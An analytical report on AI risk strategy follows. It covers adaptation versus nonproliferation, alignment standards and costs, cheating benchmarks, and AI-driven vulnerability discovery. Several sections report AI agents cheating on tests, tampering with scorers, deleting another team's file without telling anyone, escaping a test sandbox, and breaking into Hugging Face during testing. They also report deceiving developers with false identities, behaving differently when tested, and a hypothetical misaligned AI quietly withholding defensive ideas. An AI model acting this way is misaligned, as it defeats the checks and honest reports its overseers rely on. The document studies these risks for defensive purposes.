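In Commey's illustrative baseline, attackers take a little over a year on average to find a substitute, so λ is 0.95. If defenders take six months on average to deploy and the window also lasts six months, they have a 52 percent chance of finishing in time. Doubling the window to a year raises this chance to 64 percent. Halving the average deployment time instead raises it to 74 percent. In this example, faster deployment helps more than a longer delay because it also protects against attackers who don't wait for the release.

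### Avoid, defend, remedy

Defenders can reduce harm without stopping every attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how far it spreads. The paper compares this to building flood defenses in a warming climate rather than cutting emissions.

In Bernardi and colleagues' framework, someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, and someone uses it dangerously, causing initial harm that leads to wider damage. Once the capability has spread, people can adapt by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying the damage that follows. Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to deceptive emails and to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers.

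| | Deceptive emails that steal company secrets | AI takes over important decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make staff contact details harder to find | Restrict automation in high-stakes work |
| Defend | Train staff and limit access to secrets | Require human approval and audit decisions |
| Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones to mislead thieves | Remove harmful AI systems from their posts |

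The effects of the three kinds of measures multiply, because expected damage is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each success. Halving each factor cuts expected damage to an eighth. But for an engineered pandemic, remedies may come too late for millions of people, so most of the reduction has to come from avoidance and defense.

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. They warn that a society can know what to do and still act too slowly. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well known, and AI may change too quickly to allow such delays.

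There is little evidence that current efforts would be adequate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe them as "uneven and largely untested" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage, and hardly anyone has assessed how well most measures work against AI-related harm. The report dates from February, before Mythos, so it does not cover the defensive work that followed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, notes that recent incidents have improved understanding of how to respond, but that preparing for unknown ones remains difficult.

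Money is also short. The UK's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in total for projects to protect society's systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience, but Bengio and colleagues still consider the known spending small compared with overall investment in AI. They say the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single company or agency has enough reason to pay for it.

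### Whether to restrict access or build resilience

If defenders cannot prepare in time, governments could try to keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers indefinitely, an approach called nonproliferation. Its supporters argue that some terrorists will certainly try to use such capabilities and that even one successful attack could kill millions. Toner agrees that the danger is real but thinks indefinite restriction is the wrong response.

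She takes her main example from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. Their plan has three pillars:

- Compute security means tracking advanced chips so that they do not reach attackers.
- Information security means protecting the weights of models that people could misuse.
- AI safeguards are technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

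Toner accepts that all three could have a place in a broader strategy, but she argues that enforcing them against a given level of capability becomes harder every year. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

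The falling cost of AI has the same effect. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and the requirement falls sixfold a year. After three years, training it would take about 460 chips, and after five years about 13. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, agrees that control would probably become infeasible once a single consumer chip was enough.

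But governments might be able to slow the fall in the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Barnett's proposal includes limits on research that makes AI more capable or easier to train on scattered chips. If such limits reduced the yearly fall from sixfold to twofold, the same model would still need about 3,100 chips after five years. Limiting research is the best answer to Toner's uranium example, but it would make the restrictions more intrusive. Inspectors might have to interview researchers regularly about their work, which would accomplish much less if AI systems were doing the research.

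Barnett also argues that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few, so containing it would mean monitoring far more places. Its developer could promise to delete it, but other countries might be unable to confirm that every copy was gone.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on controlling a single bottleneck. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, but the core techniques of AI are widely known, and rival states can match the frontier within months. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, a government would eventually need to control open-weight releases, access to commercial models and perhaps researchers' movements. If a breakthrough then made training much cheaper, these controls could fail in a society that had done little else to prepare.

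Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to spread defenses across society and point to cybersecurity as a precedent. For years, defenders have made good use of freely available tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. If the US government had succeeded in restricting encryption in the 1990s, it would have held back a technology that now protects online banking. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was painful, when fifteen-year-olds could knock major websites offline. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real risks from AI.

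The precedent is less reassuring for attacks that kill many people at once. Computer users could learn from thousands of worms and break-ins because almost all were survivable. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the practical steps an attacker must still take after AI has provided the information, such as getting materials and specialized equipment. Controls on those steps would help wherever the attacker got the information, but they may not be ready in time.

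Restrictions can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. In Commey's baseline, 61 percent of well-resourced attackers would find a substitute within a year, compared with 50 percent of defenders. Immediate release would therefore give more new capability to defenders than to these attackers. It would also help amateurs who could not find a substitute, so Commey does not conclude that release is always better. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate open release with safeguards was best in 44 percent of cases, a head start for defenders in 31 percent and permanent control in 18 percent. These percentages depend heavily on which assumptions Commey included, so they are not probabilities.

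In July 2026, the security team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried to use commercial models to help analyze a break-in by an AI agent. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans imply. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, mainly want to delay open releases by a year or two and stop China from stealing American models. She supports limited delays too. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay may help defenders. They suspect that governments favor restrictions partly because a president can impose them on a few companies, whereas resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies.

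Disagreement remains over capabilities for which no adequate defense is likely to arrive in time. Their falling cost makes permanent restriction implausible unless governments also slow the research, but widespread access would be reckless. A temporary delay is easier to justify when someone has a funded plan for using the time.

### When progress is too fast for adaptation

Toner concedes that her strategy could fail. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic upheaval and the possibility of losing control of superintelligent AI, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

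Faster progress shortens each buffer and makes the buffers overlap. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears once a year, and defenders need two years to prepare for each. They always have two programs under way. If a new capability appears every six months instead, they have four, with the same engineers and officials and less time to finish each one.

Sometimes there may be no buffer. Toner mentions that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. If people have already downloaded those models, the capability could become widely available on the day the technique is published. Only defenses already in place would help, which favors general measures such as stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring over responses to a specific forecast.

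Toner limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines smarter than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues suggest removing a harmful AI system from its role, but that works only while people can still do so.

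## Whether every developer can afford to align its AI

In a distributed exit, many companies have to align their systems, and do so again with each new model. Some will fail. How many failures the world can survive depends on which systems have to be aligned.

### Three standards

The strictest standard, that every capable system must be aligned, follows from the belief that nobody could stop a misaligned superintelligence once it existed. Abram Demski comes close to this belief in a comment on Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay. He thinks such a system would probably find a better way to kill people than any they can anticipate, so he takes little comfort from defenses against the methods they have anticipated.

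Kokotajlo would accept a looser standard, in which the most powerful systems at any given time are aligned but some weaker ones may not be. Buterin's standard is looser still. He imagines a person facing a superintelligent persuader with the help of a slightly less intelligent AI loyal to that person. On this view, even the strongest system can be misaligned, as long as there are enough nearly as capable aligned systems to contain it.

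The choice of standard makes an enormous difference to the odds. Suppose four companies are at the frontier, and each has the same independent chance of aligning its system:

| Chance that each company succeeds | All four succeed | The leader succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 6% | 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 10% | 34% |

The last column is a best case for Buterin's standard, because one aligned system may be too few to contain three others.

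Fast diffusion soon makes the strictest standard, that every developer succeeds, hard to meet. If there are twenty developers instead of four, and each has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 12 percent.

Under Kokotajlo's standard, only the leader has to succeed, but the leader can change. In the spring of 2026, four American companies had released models within about three months of the frontier, and any of them might have had the strongest system a little later. If the lead passes among all four, all four have to succeed. A careful company with a long lead would avoid this problem, but a distributed exit is supposed to prevent long leads.

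The remaining standard is to have enough aligned systems to contain the rest. It is the only one of the three that fits a world with many developers, and it depends on short lags and strong defense, which a distributed exit needs anyway. It also depends on companies failing independently. Demski doubts that they would, because even hundreds of leading companies would train their models by similar methods on similar data. If one method works for everyone or for no one, the chance is the same in every column of the table. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that bad habits can also pass directly from one agent to another. If several superintelligences were misaligned and none was aligned, Lukas Finnveden expects they would probably work together against humanity, so a large number of companies is no protection in itself.

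### What alignment costs

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the general performance that a model loses when its developer trains it to be safe. If Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests, then

tax = Φ(before safety training) − Φ(after safety training).

If a model scores 80 before safety training and 77 after, the alignment tax is 3 points. The paper proposes to lower this tax by limiting safety training to changes that should, to a first approximation, not affect general performance.

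This definition leaves out money and time, and time may matter most in a race. Lost performance can be expressed as a delay. If the best models gain 1.5 points a month on the same tests, a loss of 3 points puts a company two months behind.

Faster progress makes lost performance matter less and lost time matter more. If models gain 3 points a month, a developer can make up the same 3-point loss in one month. But a company that spends three extra months on safety testing falls behind by a factor of 1.2 when capability doubles every year, and 2.8 when it doubles every two months. In an accelerating takeoff, careful testing therefore puts a developer further behind, unless AI speeds up the testing too.

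Whether a company under competition accepts the alignment tax depends on its lead and on what its rivals do. A company with a two-month lead can accept a one-month delay and still be ahead, but a four-month delay would put it two months behind. If every company accepts the same delay, their order doesn't change, so all of them might welcome a rule that bound everyone. Without such a rule, each can gain by skipping the alignment work while the others do it.

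Some alignment work pays for itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. No customer wants to buy that agent, so its developer has a commercial reason to improve it. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people, and they would find it hard to tell whether they had received any.

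Benchmarks can also make honesty appear to reduce a model's ability. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models a set of 23 hacking exercises. On average the models passed 41.5 percent of them, but only 26.1 percent without cheating, for example by looking up published solutions. A developer that eliminated this cheating could lower its model's average score by up to 15 points without reducing its real ability. This is a false alignment tax, but the developer could still lose customers who choose a model by its scores.

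### Whether the tax exceeds a three-month lead

Kokotajlo estimates the alignment tax at more than three months, which is longer than the largest gap he would like to see between the leading companies. A company that spent that time on alignment while the others did not would fall out of the leading group. Small gaps let the companies contain one another, but they also leave each company no time to spare for alignment.

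He gave no calculation for the three months, and nobody can measure how much time a method that does not exist yet would take. In November, Anthropic decided to postpone pretraining its next model by six weeks, which shows that a leading company will sometimes give up time voluntarily. But six weeks is only half of the three months, and a company may be less willing to delay when it believes the race is about to be decided.

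Davidson, who expects a takeover to take years, thinks a careful company could finish six months late and still be in time, so one success among several companies would still help a great deal. Under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, defenders are safe if the attack takes longer than their lag and their defense time combined. Suppose a company that was level with its rivals loses four months to the alignment tax and then needs six months to build defenses. It will be ready in time if the attack takes more than ten months. If the attack takes two years and the defenses take one, the tax could be almost twelve months. If the attack takes only a few weeks, the company would be too late even with no tax.

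The size of the tax therefore doesn't determine whether Davidson's optimism or Kokotajlo's pessimism is warranted. It also matters which developer succeeds at alignment. In the darker ending of AI 2027, Kokotajlo explains, academics or minor companies might work out in 2028 how to align a human-level AI. By then the leading company's misaligned system is far ahead, and it may obstruct them with regulation and distractions. An aligned AI can contain a stronger one only if it has enough chips and influence, and small organizations usually lack both.

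### Whether alignment methods spread

Careful companies would be at less of a disadvantage if good alignment methods were cheap and public. Companies have a reason to share these methods that they don't have with other discoveries, because a rival's misaligned system endangers everyone, including a company that could have prevented it by sharing. But a method that stops agents from cheating also makes them better products, which gives companies a reason to keep it secret.

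One promising method is already public. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on how AI is portrayed in its training data. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. For one version, about 1 percent of the training data consisted of invented news articles, lectures, stories and other texts in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then gave each version thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or deceive people.

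The ordinary version chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the version trained on the added documents. On dilemmas that the documents had not covered, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate only from 45 to 31 percent. The advantage of the added documents persisted after later training in helpfulness and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the version trained on the added documents.

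Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added them only in the last tenth of pretraining, so a company could apply the method to an existing model without starting again. They published their models, data and tests. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of advanced chip time. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour, that would cost $60,000, which a poorly funded developer could afford.

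The results may not hold for much stronger systems. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment in the data), each run used about 2 × 10^22 operations, less than a four-thousandth of the 10^26 that Kaplan discussed. The dilemmas were also multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the right answer can predict how a good AI assistant would behave, but it might behave differently during a week of unsupervised work. The experiment is good evidence that some alignment is cheap and easy to copy, but it provides little evidence about whether that alignment would be enough.

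### When users can retrain the model

Users can undo the alignment of an open-weight model by modifying it. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measured the drawbacks of safety training by comparing models from four widely used families with copies whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The copies kept most of their capabilities. A developer may therefore spend months teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a user can undo that work and publish the modified model.

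Even if safeguards were no burden to the developer, users who download a model could remove them, so this problem is separate from a high alignment tax. A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair a weak safeguard for all users at once, but it can do none of this for downloaded copies.

Users could also damage a model's alignment by accident. Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August on models that learned to cheat during training and later misbehaved more seriously. A small firm might retrain an open-weight model to score well on an automatic check of its bookkeeping. If the firm unknowingly rewards cheating, the agent could become less trustworthy in general.

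Open-weight models therefore make it impossible to meet the standard that every capable system is aligned. The other two standards are easier to meet as long as the altered copies are weaker than the best aligned systems. By one measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind, so defenders have a lead of about three months, and only if they use the newer models.

### Kimi's missing lessons

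Users can remove a model's refusals, so a developer might do better never to teach it dangerous skills. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and trial-and-error exercises but kept general programming. Moonshot said it did not want its open releases to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

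Problems with the predecessor, Kimi K3, had given Moonshot good reason to act. The British and American government institutes that test AI found that K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking and that the model helped with it without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In August, K3 also drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Regulation may have been another motive, since China had just proposed banning exports of AI technology for producing malware.

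On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the filtered model solved 81 percent of the tasks, and a similar version without the filtering solved 90.5 percent. The earlier K3 had solved 33.3 percent, so filtering reduced the gain over K3 from 57.2 points to 47.7, or by about a sixth. Moonshot released K3 and the filtered model 99 days apart. If progress was steady over that period, filtering set hacking ability back by a little over two weeks.

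The filtering seems to have done little harm to K3.1 Pro's coding ability. The model scored 65.7 percent on a demanding test of coding agents, less than a point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. However, measuring the filtering's effect would require giving the unfiltered version the same test.

The benefit of the filtering was also small. K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than the model it replaced and roughly matches Mythos 5, perhaps because general programming skill supplies most of what an attacker needs. An attacker who wants more can use a rival's open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent according to Moonshot. Someone with suitable data could also train the missing knowledge back in. That takes more work than removing refusals, so the filtering should at least hold back attackers with little skill or money.

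Filtering also affects defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organizations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so a filter strong enough to stop attackers would probably make the model less useful to a hospital's security team.

### How much developers differ

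On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or crossing a boundary they should have respected. The company gave 20 models 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

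| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
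| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table could be due to chance. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But one model cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred and another in more than half, and that gap is too large to be due to chance.

A shortage of money can't explain the differences in rates. Google is among the richest companies in the world, yet its models' rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. OpenAI's cheaper model, Sol, did almost as well as its flagship, so a low rate does not require the most expensive system. Anthropic cut its rate by more than two thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. What a company did with a particular model seems to matter more than how much it could have spent.

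That is encouraging, since effort and know-how can spread faster than wealth. But the test does not measure what each improvement cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have done badly because it belongs to an older generation, because it is a smaller model or because Google had other priorities, and the scores don't show which. They also don't show whether the developers of the open-weight models lacked resources or interest. The best of those four models scored 16.6 percent, slightly better than Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so a developer that publishes its weights won't necessarily end up at the bottom of the table.

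The ranking also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on a test of whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Gray Swan also measured how often a single attempt to get help with biological weapons gets past a model's safeguards, and found rates of 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, fifty of them would have a 77 percent chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once. A company that hosts its model can notice repeated failures and block the user, but it can't monitor attempts on a copy the user has downloaded.

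Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its tests measure how models behave, and a company's general safety practice is harder to rate from outside. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Most such measures are voluntary, and a company that has a plan may not follow it. METR found some of the evidence behind Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, but Anthropic had at least allowed an outside review. Companies that allow none are harder to judge and may well have the most to hide.

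### Whether alignment is getting easier

The hopeful case is that developers keep finding cheap ways to make models behave better. Anthropic's and Google's newer models cheat much less than their older ones, and adding good examples to the training data lowers performance by a few points at most. When Kouremetis gave the 22 models a stern instruction with a list of forbidden shortcuts and a warning that cheating meant failure, the share of attempts with cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Such an instruction costs almost nothing, and any developer or user can copy it.

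But the remaining cheating was harder to remove. Eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest instruction, and four cheated more after Kouremetis told them not to. Some switched from searching the web to probing the test's own computer systems. If each further reduction costs more than the last, a low cost for removing the first three quarters is a poor guide to the cost of removing the rest.

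More serious evidence comes from models that know the rules and break them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses the break-in alongside similar incidents involving Anthropic's agents. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, studied cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, counting any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. All five frontier models cheated. When asked afterwards, they admitted less than half the time that the behavior was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The true rates of cheating could be higher, because the AI that AISI used to search the records may have missed cases.

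Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how much depends on the choice of test. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises, with the filters that normally block such behavior switched off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model attempted unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had, and that it deceived software developers with false identities. Less than two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of any model on Gray Swan's list. OpenAI may have corrected the problem between the two versions. Alternatively, a model can be honest in ordinary office tasks and still exceed its authorization when its task is hacking. Giving both versions the same two tests would help decide between these explanations.

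Harm can also rise while the rate of misbehavior falls. If agents cheat in 4 percent of a million runs, there are 40,000 incidents. If the rate drops to 1 percent but use grows to ten million runs, there are 100,000. Each incident may also do more damage. AISI warns in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are more harmful and harder to detect.

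Rare failures are also expensive to rule out. If a model behaves well in n independent test runs, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand runs without a failure, the rate is probably below 0.3 percent, but a company whose agents do a million tasks a day could still see up to 3,000 failures daily at that rate. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

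Even three million would prove little if the model behaved differently outside the test. Bengio and colleagues warned in February that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, which makes testing before release less reliable. A developer that trains its model against these tests may get either an honest model or one that is good at recognizing tests, and the scores would look the same in both cases.

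The evidence for progress in alignment is strong where people can check the results, as with agents that delete files or tamper with a score. It is much weaker for systems that understand their situation better than their testers do. A distributed exit depends on aligning those systems, because people can probably contain a misaligned AI that they can easily catch.

Kokotajlo argued that a misaligned AI could appear to pursue many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it from taking over. Davidson suggested that a company could catch such an AI by asking it for the fifty most promising defensive technologies and having human experts draw up their own list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, the company would have reason to suspect it and could train it not to withhold such ideas. Davidson doubted that a company would go to so much trouble. Kokotajlo replied that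 even if some employees concluded that the AI was evil, they could not persuade enough of their colleagues. The comparison also works only while the experts can recognize the best ideas themselves.

Another commenter, elifland, thought that learning to evaluate alignment mattered more than learning to build an aligned human-level AI. Even the loosest of the three standards supports this priority, because a city that wants an aligned AI to protect it from the other AIs has to be able to tell which one is aligned.

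## Whether defenders can keep pace in cybersecurity

AI has already changed both attack and defense in cybersecurity, which makes the field a good test of whether defenders can keep up. In 2026, defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. This gap is dangerous while it lasts, but important software could still eventually have few flaws left to find.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

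A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an outsider can use, for example to read private files or take over the machine. An attacker has to find a vulnerability and write an exploit, which is code that uses it. Defenders also have to find the vulnerability, confirm it is real, write a fix (a patch) and install it on every machine that runs the program.

| Step | How AI helps attackers | How AI helps defenders |
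|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Searches public code and finished programs | Searches the same code, and private code as well |
| Building an attack | Writes the exploit, sometimes starting from a published fix | Shows whether a reported flaw is real |
| Writing the fix | Little direct help | Drafts and tests the patch |
| Installing it | Finds machines that lack the patch | Some help with testing, but people still approve and schedule the change |

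Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Models have also become better at writing exploits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates and run a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

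A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the code before and after the fix shows where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, so keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready protects users less than it used to. Sometimes the clue appears well before users are protected. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses cases where developers have fixed a flaw in their newest code but not in a version they have released to users. Such cases used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find.

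Installing a fix is the slowest step for defenders. A hospital has to find every machine that runs the affected program, because an attacker needs only one that it missed. It also has to check that the new version works with its medical equipment and find a time to restart everything.

Suppose a hospital installs a patch on its machines at a steady pace over 60 days, and an attacker needs 30 days to build an exploit from the published patch. Half the machines are still vulnerable when the exploit is ready. If AI makes every step except installation ten times faster, the exploit is ready after 3 days, when 95 percent of the machines are still vulnerable. The hospital is worse off even though AI has sped up the attacker and the patch's developer equally. A faster patch does help against an attacker who finds the flaw independently, because it leaves that attacker less time.

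Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines because independent discovery of the same flaw is becoming more common. From January 1, 2027, developers will have 30 days to fix a serious flaw before Anthropic publishes it, and 45 days for other flaws, instead of 90 days for all flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day rule assumed a flaw would probably stay private for months. The company will negotiate separate schedules where 30 or 45 days is unrealistic, as it can be for critical infrastructure or flaws in a technical standard.

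### Why software may favor defense in the end

In his response to AI 2027, Buterin argues that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense. Developers see their code before attackers do. If they have an AI that is very good at finding flaws, they can run it on every change and release the program only when it finds nothing more. An attacker who runs the same AI on the released program should find nothing either. For critical code, developers can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only some inputs.

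Buterin supports this with a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from an AI-generated survey, and with the spread of sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it cannot affect the rest of the machine. The survey is weak evidence, and Anthropic's list of published flaws supports him better. Most of the entries listed in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities, are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Developers can prevent most such errors by using a memory-safe programming language, and AI makes it easier to rewrite old programs in one. But the list also includes flaws in the antivirus scanner ClamAV and in Firecracker, which isolates programs that share a server, so security tools and sandboxes need the same treatment.

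Buterin expects two kinds of bugs to survive. One kind arises because human intentions are complicated. A hospital might specify a records system that lets every doctor open every file when it meant to allow only the patient's own doctors, and a proof that the system met its specification would not reveal the mistake. The other kind survives in software where security is not critical, because developers will use AI to write more code instead of safer code. He thinks neither kind will let an attacker take control of "the thing keeping us alive". This is plausible for a well-isolated system, but attackers often enter through an unimportant program and use the passwords they find there to reach an important one.

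Buterin's argument also requires defenders to have an AI about as good as the attacker's. If a developer's model finds 95 percent of a program's 200 flaws, ten are left for a better model to find. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. When one model finds no flaws, that is therefore weak evidence that the next will find none. Buterin accepts that if only an attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, the attacker would find many bugs in the short term, and he admits to being more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts.

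Buterin's argument is harder to apply to old systems. A proof about new hospital software does not protect a scanner that runs fifteen-year-old code and whose manufacturer has closed. Hardware is also a problem, because a proof about software assumes that the chip works as described, and an owner usually cannot fix a faulty chip by downloading an update. Buterin wants manufacturers of critical hardware to build verification into production. That would protect new equipment, but many institutions cannot afford to replace what they have.

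### The comparison with fuzzers

Kapoor and Narayanan offer free bug-finding tools as a precedent for AI. These include fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs and check for crashes. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two explain that attackers could download fuzzers too, but defenders could use them more effectively because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. The cyberdefense industry also paid for much of the tools' development.

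The comparison works well for finding flaws in private software. A company can give an AI its source code and a working copy of its system, while an outsider may have only the finished program. Defenders of open-source software have less of this advantage because attackers can read the same code.

The comparison with fuzzers works less well for the steps after a bug is found. A fuzzer reports a crash, but someone with rare skills then has to turn the crash into an exploit. Mythos Preview can do both. A fuzzer also cannot read a patch and work out what it fixed. The shortage of skilled attackers therefore gave defenders some protection even when the tools were free, and AI removes much of that protection. AI also helps defenders, however, because it can write patches, which fuzzers cannot. The history of fuzzers gives good reason to think that openly available bug finders can make software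 safer, but it offers little guidance on what happens when bugs are suddenly found faster than they can be fixed.

### What Project Glasswing found and developers fixed

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to share Mythos Preview with selected defenders. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organizations had access at first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

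OpenAI took a similar approach in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first.

Defenders had a short head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, were released five months later. The first Glasswing partners therefore had about seven months to prepare, and the June group had about five.

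Within about a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, most of them in software that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to follow because the company publishes running totals. The May figures below come from Anthropic's first update and from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026), which counts flaws of every severity.

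| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported roughly 21 flaws a day, and developers patched about 3 a day.

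These figures may make developers look slower than they are. Outside experts had not checked 3,225 of the reports, some of which may be false alarms, and Anthropic probably misses some fixes that developers make without announcing them. But the figures may also overstate how well users are protected, because a patch protects only those who install it.

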